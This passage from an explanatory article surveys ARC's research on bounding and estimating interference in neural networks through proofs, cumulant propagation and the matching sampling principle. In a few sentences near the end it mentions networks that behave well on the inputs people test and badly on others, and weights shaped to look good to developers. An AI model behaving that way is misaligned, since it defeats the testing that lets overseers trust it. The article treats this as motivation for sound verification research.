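Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The proof uses only the strongest feature on a given input to account for each neuron, and counts the contributions of all the others as error. In a standard crosscoder for a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 percent of the total absolute input from features. The other 70 percent includes interference, but also input from features that the neuron may usefully combine.

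The resulting bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but useless for the whole model. Adding a penalty for these interactions during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share to 80 percent but also increased reconstruction error by 20 percent. The language model didn't change, so the improvement came from describing its activations with features that interact less.

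### What a computer can check exactly

If the feature directions are known, it is easy to find the worst input for a single linear readout. Suppose feature values lie between 0 and 1 and at most k other features are active. Each active feature adds its overlap times its value to the readout, regardless of the other features' values. The interference is therefore highest when the k features with the largest positive overlaps all have value 1, and we can find these features by sorting the overlaps. Similarly, the interference is lowest when the features with the most negative overlaps have value 1.

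For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, checking every readout takes about 100 billion multiplications, mostly to compute the overlaps. So for a given set of directions, a proof could establish the exact worst-case interference, which we estimated earlier to be about 2.0 for 20 active features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact, computable test for the toy model's output, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when every feature is 0 or 1. The test determines whether some choice of biases makes the output positive for exactly the active features on every input with at most k active features. For unit-length directions, we can derive a condition for each feature's readout. When the feature is inactive, its readout can gain at most the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. When the feature is active, its readout has a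 signal of 1 and can lose at most the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists if the maximum gain and maximum loss add up to less than 1.

For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this condition should hold up to k = 4. From the coherence alone, we could guarantee it only up to k = 3. Our earlier estimate for typical inputs was 13 active features.

The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that random Gaussian directions handle every input with up to about √(m/ln d) active features, and that suitable directions with low coherence can handle about m/ln d on nearly every input when the active features are random. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) describes the same gap in terms of width. A width proportional to k ln d is enough for one fixed set of k active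 features, instead of the roughly k² needed to cover every set.

### A property that is likely but hard to certify

Sorting no longer works when a claim depends on how all the active features combine. The squared length of the activation vector is an example:

|h|² = Σ_i f_i² + Σ_{i≠j} f_i f_j (w_i·w_j).

Whether adding a feature makes h longer or shorter depends on which other features are active, so we can't choose the worst features one at a time.

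The restricted isometry condition from the section on readouts is a claim of this kind. In its exact form, a matrix W of feature directions has the *restricted isometry property* at order k, with distortion δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|²

for every list of feature values f with at most k nonzero entries. In other words, no combination of k or fewer features nearly cancels out or becomes much longer than it should.

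The property matters because it gives different sparse inputs different activation vectors. Two inputs with k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so this holds if W has the property at order 2k. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a distortion below 1/√2 at order 2k is enough for basis pursuit to find the right feature values.

Random directions very likely have this property. For any one group of k features, the probability that random directions violate it falls exponentially as m grows. If k is small enough compared with m/ln d, these probabilities add up to almost zero even over the many possible groups. With a million dimensions and ten million features, m/ln d is about 62,000, though the actual limit on k also depends on δ and constant factors.

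This argument is about how the feature directions were drawn, so it can't guarantee anything about a particular matrix. Training could have produced a group of features that nearly cancel, leaving later layers with almost no trace of that combination. Checking every group is infeasible because there are far too many.

*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proved that testing for the property is NP-hard. An efficient test for all matrices would give efficient solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe cannot be solved efficiently. The proof shows that such a test could determine whether some set of k columns of a matrix is linearly dependent, a problem already known to be NP-hard. But the proof uses a distortion extremely close to 1. It also applies to the hardest matrices, which leaves open whether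 random matrices are easier to test.

*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) studies certifiers that never accept a matrix without the property but accept nearly all random ones. When k is below about √(m/ln d), checking the largest overlap is enough. Once k is well above √m, their evidence suggests that any certifier needs about d^(k²/m) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A known algorithm achieves this by searching all groups of about k²/m features. With m = 1 million dimensions, d = 10 million features and k = 10,000, it would have to search more than 10⁵⁰⁰ groups of 100 features.

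The evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who hid a violation in random matrices by altering their distribution so that one unknown combination of about k features nearly cancels. A certifier would have to accept the ordinary random matrices and reject the altered ones, so it could tell them apart. They proved that a large class of tests, based on polynomials of limited degree in the matrix's entries, can't tell them apart. To extend this result to other algorithms, they relied on the *low-degree conjecture*, which roughly predicts that if these polynomials fail on a natural problem of this kind, every comparably fast algorithm fails too.

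General versions of that conjecture are false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved a version that covers slower algorithms. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then disproved the standard polynomial-time version. Mao constructed random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from completely random ones, although a fast algebraic test can recognize them even after some noise is added.

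These counterexamples weaken the inference from low-degree polynomials to all algorithms, but they don't provide a fast certifier for restricted isometry, and the result about low-degree polynomials still holds. Ding and colleagues had already noted that the formal conjecture didn't quite cover their matrices. Restricted isometry therefore has a good probabilistic explanation but, for larger k, no known short certificate, though nobody has proved that one can't exist.

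### What a regular arrangement makes provable

Low coherence gives a short proof that small groups of directions are nearly orthogonal. If the coherence is μ, then in any group of k unit-length directions, the absolute overlaps between one direction and the others sum to at most (k − 1)μ. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, the eigenvalues of the group's Gram matrix differ from 1 by at most the same amount. The restricted isometry property therefore holds at order k with constant δ whenever (k − 1)μ ≤ δ.

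A regular arrangement lowers μ and extends this guarantee. The 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.18, so with δ = ½ the guarantee covers groups of three. The ten mutually unbiased bases from the section on random directions form a set of about the same size with a coherence of 1/32, so the guarantee covers groups of 17. They also satisfy the condition for thresholding up to k = 16, compared with 4 for the random directions. If the arrangement follows a known formula, a proof can derive the coherence from it without computing every overlap.

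The coherence can't fall much below 1/√m when d is much larger than m, so even for the best arrangement, it can certify only groups of up to about δ√m features. With a million dimensions and δ = ½, that is about 500 features. Ding and colleagues report that only one known explicit construction has the property for groups larger than order √m, and it exceeds that limit only slightly.

### Explaining how terms cancel

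A proof can do much better than the worst case if it includes a reason the terms cancel. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found such a reason in a small transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59. Its 512 neurons fall into groups, each handling waves of one frequency q.

Within a group, each neuron has a phase φ, an angle that determines which inputs activate it. The neuron's effect on the score of a possible answer c is roughly proportional to

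ReLU(cos(q(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(qc + 2φ),

apart from a factor that all neurons in the group share. These contributions can be positive or negative, and many of them cancel. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve. The integral equals ⅔ cos(q(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

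The proof then only has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to summarize exactly, and an absolute value. For the absolute-value part, the magnitude of the curve's slope is at most 2, so each rectangle's error depends only on its width and its distance from the neuron's phase. A single pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

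For the four frequencies in the main model, this method gave upper bounds on relative error of 0.48 to 0.70, including an allowance for imperfect phases. Bounds below 1 are informative, but the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the difference remains because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate that cancellation with little computation.

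They also trained 150 other models, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. The integral was a good approximation for 82 percent of the frequencies in those 100 models, and the median bound for those frequencies was 47 percent of a naive bound. As with the attention models, the study didn't show that the canceling terms came from superposition.

### Cancellation that depends on the data

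The cancellation in the modular-addition model holds for every pair of numbers because it comes from the arrangement of the weights. Other cancellations depend on which features occur together. Suppose feature 1 has an overlap of 0.3 with feature 2 and −0.3 with feature 3. If features 2 and 3 always occur together at equal strength during training, their interference on feature 1 is zero. With ten such pairs the interference is still zero, but an input that activates only the ten features with positive overlaps produces an interference of 3, three times the signal. A proof can use this cancellation only by assuming that the features in each pair have equal values, so it doesn't cover inputs where they differ.

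Similarly, a proof that a ReLU readout exactly recovers opposite pairs of features has to assume that the two features in a pair never occur together.

A guarantee about average accuracy also applies only to the distribution it was proved for. Gross and colleagues could weight all inputs equally because their task had only 16.8 million possible inputs. Even so, a certified accuracy of 0.953 allows the model to fail on up to 4.7 percent of inputs, and an adversary could look for those. For a language model, a similar guarantee over its training text would still hold if all the failures fell on inputs that were rare in training but common in use.

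## When can interference be estimated instead of bounded?

A *heuristic estimate* replaces the worst-case assumptions of a proof with the presumption of independence introduced in the first section, so it comes without a guarantee.

One test case was a transformer from the previous section that outputs the largest of four numbers. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, drafted an estimate of its accuracy that roughly follows the cubic proof but replaces worst-case assumptions about error terms with approximations of their actual values. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. But unlike a valid lower bound, the estimate could exceed the true accuracy.

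### Twenty interference terms

Suppose 20 active features each add one interference term to the readout of an inactive feature. Over many inputs, each term has mean 0 and variance 1/1,000, as in the running example of random directions. The readout is a false positive if the terms sum to more than 0.5. Twenty terms of typical size, 0.032, would sum to 0.63 if they were all positive, so a proof that ignores their signs can't rule out a false positive.

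If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

(20/1,000) × (1 + 19ρ).

The table treats the total as Gaussian. The last column gives the average output if the total goes through a ReLU instead of a threshold.

| Correlation of each pair | Standard deviation of total | Chance of exceeding 0.5 | Average ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | 2 × 10⁻² | 0.096 |
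| −0.04 | 0.069 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.028 |

A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of 20 terms nearly triples the variance of their sum. The correlation is easy to overlook because each term predicts only 1 percent of another's variance, but its effect adds up over 190 pairs. Assuming independence would then underestimate the chance of a false report by a factor of about 90. If the correlation were −0.04, the same assumption would overestimate that chance by a factor of more than 700 million. Overlooking a positive correlation is the more dangerous mistake if the estimate is meant to show that a failure is rare.

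Averages are much less sensitive to dependence. The average ReLU output differs from the independent case by a factor of 1.7 in one direction and 2 in the other. Assuming independence can therefore be good enough for estimating a network's average error, even when it is useless for estimating its rarest errors.

Correlated features don't always produce aligned interference. If two features have a correlation of 0.1, their interference terms have a correlation of 0.1 when their overlaps with the readout have the same sign, and -0.1 when the signs differ. If the signs are random, about half of the correlations between terms become negative, and the positive and negative correlations mostly cancel. The estimate is wrong when training has matched the signs of the overlaps to the correlations in the data.

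The Gaussian approximation is a further assumption. It works well for 20 independent terms that are each +0.032 or −0.032 with equal probability. Their total exceeds 0.5 only if at least 18 are positive, which also has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In the last row of the table, however, the tiny probability depends almost entirely on the approximation. If the terms have a different distribution with the same variances and correlations, their total can reach 0.5 on up to 1.9 percent of inputs. Estimating the probability of a very rare failure therefore requires knowing more about the terms than their variances and pairwise correlations.

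### How much is an explanation worth?

ARC calls its measure from the first section *surprise accounting*. It adds an explanation's length in bits to the surprise that remains. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the predicted chance of TRUE from ½ to ¾, which reduces the total to about 107 bits. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

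The same calculation applies to the 20 interference terms. Suppose their correlation is 0.1, and we record on 1,000 independent inputs whether the total exceeds 0.5. We should see this about 19 times, but would expect it only 0.2 times if we assumed independence. Using the correct correlation saves about 97 bits on average, so an explanation of the correlation is worth having if it takes fewer bits than that. If the correlation were −0.04, the saving would be only 0.3 bits, because we would expect false reports to be rare under either assumption. These observations would therefore give little reason to look for cancellation, even though assuming independence would enormously overstate the risk.

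### Propagating statistics through a network

Correlations belong to a family of statistics called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues introduced *cumulant propagation*, which calculates these statistics layer by layer without running the network on any input.

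Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a more accurate version for multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each hidden layer then applies a nonlinear function to every neuron. In their networks, every layer has n neurons, the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian as well. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over all inputs. It works as follows:

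1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass them through the weight matrix A. The list of means μ becomes Aμ, and the table of covariances C becomes ACAᵀ. A cumulant of order k involves k copies of A. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Pass them through the nonlinear function. The algorithm writes the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables, and calculates the new cumulants from the old ones. It leaves out terms that should be small.
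4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, keeping cumulants up to some order K, and report the means at the output.

After the first weight matrix, the covariance of two neurons is the overlap of their weight vectors, so the covariance matrix is a Gram matrix, like the one for feature directions. Its entries have the statistics of random overlaps, but the algorithm uses their exact values for the given network. The algorithm assumes independence only for relations it doesn't track.

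A ReLU shows what the algorithm can safely leave out in step 3. If two neurons have Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a network of width 256, a typical correlation ρ after the first matrix is 1/√256, or about 0.06. Keeping only the first term of the series then gives a covariance about 2 percent too low. But the variance of a single neuron is its covariance with itself, for which ρ = 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of the true value of 0.34, an error of 27 percent at any width.

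Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. They expand powers of the nonlinear function as well as the function itself, which for K = 2 gives exact variances for Gaussian inputs. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order, which for K = 1 is the sum of the variances. Without these two adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

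### When does this beat sampling?

The usual way to estimate an average output is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. Reaching a mean squared error of about ε² takes about 1/ε² inputs. Each input requires about n² operations, so the total number of operations is proportional to n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same order of error as sampling with compute proportional to n/ε², which is less by a factor of the width n. The algorithm stores the high-order cumulants in compressed form, and without this compression it is only guaranteed to match sampling. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width goes to infinity. The error is averaged over random weights, and the target ε² must be of order 1/n² or smaller, though it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. At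 a width of 256, sampling needs about 65,000 inputs to reach an ε² of 1/n².

The experiments used ReLUs, which the theorem doesn't cover. At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, or more in the best cases. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of hidden layers L roughly as (L/n)^K, so deeper networks would need to be wider.

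These comparisons count arithmetic operations and exclude repeated work that better code could avoid. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often run slower than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimized them for hardware.

The advantage was especially large for rare events, where the example with 20 terms was most sensitive to its assumptions. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 above a threshold of 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of crossing the threshold. The K = 3 algorithm used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. Its relative error was below 30 percent even for probabilities near 2 in a million, about 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such events.

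Every layer of these networks has as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the networks don't store sparse features in superposition. The results therefore show that one can accurately estimate the combined effect of many random overlaps, including through several nonlinear layers, but not that the overlaps in a trained network are random enough for the same method to work.

### What changes when training chooses the weights?

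Cumulant propagation can fail even when only one layer is trained. ARC doesn't expect it to work for a network with a very wide hidden layer, random weights into that layer and trained weights out of it. After training, the largest cumulants aren't necessarily those of low order, so the algorithm could discard the statistics that matter most.

The reason is the same kind of alignment as in the earlier example. Suppose the hidden layer has 256 neurons, and v_i is the weight from neuron i to the output. The third-order cumulant of the weighted sum includes a term

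v_i v_j v_k κ_ijk

for every group of three neurons, where κ_ijk is their joint third-order cumulant. There are about 2.8 million such groups. If the signs of these terms are random, their total is typically about 1,700 times the size of one term. If training makes just 51 percent of the terms positive and 49 percent negative, the total is about 55,000 times the size of one term. A small bias in each term can therefore make a cumulant important that would be negligible with random weights.

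Training can also produce a distribution whose higher cumulants are larger than its lower ones. Suppose the trained weights make the weighted sum close to x_1x_2, the product of two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The product also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth and sixth cumulants are 6 and 120. It exceeds 3 on about 1 percent of inputs, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance does so on only 0.13 percent. A Gaussian estimate based on the exact mean and variance would therefore underestimate this probability by a factor of about seven.

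A short explanation, "the weighted sum is x_1x_2", would correct the estimate. ARC's proposed method for the two-layer case generalizes this idea by approximating the sum with a polynomial in the inputs and giving the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as *advice*, meaning extra information about the network's structure. This is possible if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of inputs that sampling would use. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the coefficients while the network trains.

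The coefficients determine all the cumulants of the weighted sum, but calculating the cumulants requires an infinite series. ARC can approximate the series by brute force if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For hidden layers that are large but not vastly wider than the input, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but not a complete solution.

For networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected to reduce the loss, and a random part. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and an inductive step that would update the advice after each step of training. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. For a toy network with antipodal pairs of features, this distribution could specify which features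 are opposite and leave the orientation of each pair random. ARC doesn't think the proposal works exactly as stated, and the inductive step doesn't exist yet.

Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of sampled losses, which was possible because the estimates are differentiable. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method lost accuracy once the weights were no longer random. They also cite earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who used means and covariances to train small classifiers of handwritten digits. Low-order statistics can therefore be enough for some trained networks, but no known guarantee specifies which ones.

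### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that an estimator with a good enough explanation never has to do worse than sampling. It says that every network architecture has a suitable estimator. For every choice of weights, there is then an explanation, at most about as long as the weights themselves, with which the estimator meets three conditions at every tolerance ε:

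- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its average squared error is no larger than the error from averaging the outputs on those inputs.
- It is *mechanistic*.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must not assume that unchecked inputs behave like the ones it has checked. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n, unless it had an explanation for why the other outputs would also be 1. This matters if a network might behave well on the inputs people test and badly on others.

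An explanation could satisfy the first two conditions by stating only the average output. To prevent this, ARC divides the network's input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value for one part and has to estimate the average output over the other. Its error is averaged over the random values, and there are usually far too many of them for the explanation to list every answer.

The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. A stronger version is that an algorithm can find the explanation alongside training, in about the same amount of time. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer explains why the finished weights may not be enough to find it. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled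 this way, one could find the structure only by recording it as training created it.

A failed estimate can't refute the principle by itself, because the explanation may have been incomplete. Winer says that when an independence assumption fails, ARC expects there to be an argument that explains the failure and can serve as advice. Concrete successes are therefore important, but there are none yet for structured networks. Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

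The successes so far involve random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector has a nonnegative inner product with each of several given random vectors. In terms of interference, this is the probability that several tied readouts are all nonnegative. For two perpendicular directions it is 0.25, and for two with an overlap of 0.1 it is 0.266. With many directions, the estimator has to account for the combined effect of many small overlaps without sampling.

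In 2026, ARC also started a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks. The first round uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's methods had begun to work less well. The announcement says that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives a less than 50 percent chance that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

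### What does an explanation have to explain?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, has published detailed objections to its plans, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the obstacles. His greatest concern is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often occur together in its training text. The estimator should treat this co-occurrence as a fact about the data. But if it treated "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, the explanation could not be used to predict whether the model would behave well in new situations.

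Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewards deeper explanations might try to derive both facts from gravity, even though the model doesn't connect them. The search could use up its compute on such questions before reaching anything relevant to safety. A third problem arises when a model's success depends on something outside it, such as a program that runs its code or the contents of the internet.

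Interference can also follow correlations in the data. For example, "December" and "Christmas" occur together in text, which can explain why overlap between their features helps the network. But we can't tell from the weights alone how often the two words will occur together in future text.

ARC replied in the comments in 2026 that its position had changed. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, the value of a queen in chess would now need an explanation. It should be possible to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent more accurately than by playing out a number of games.

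According to the reply, the search also no longer requires choosing which behaviors to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of roughly the same size that helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would use more computation on them when a question required it. In the example with 20 interference terms, the explanation would include a systematic correlation between them, while the estimator would calculate any accidental differences between individual overlaps.

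Facts about the data would still need separate treatment. Winer allows samples for these facts because training may have shaped a model's weights to look good to its developers, while nobody has optimized the outside world to fool them. ARC adds in its reply that such facts should be as simple as possible. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" wouldn't qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

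This answers Matolcsi's objection about the chess queen more fully than the one about the outside world. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and it acknowledges in its reply that this is a problem of allocating limited capacity. It proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, since these should include everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC has postponed testing this until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.
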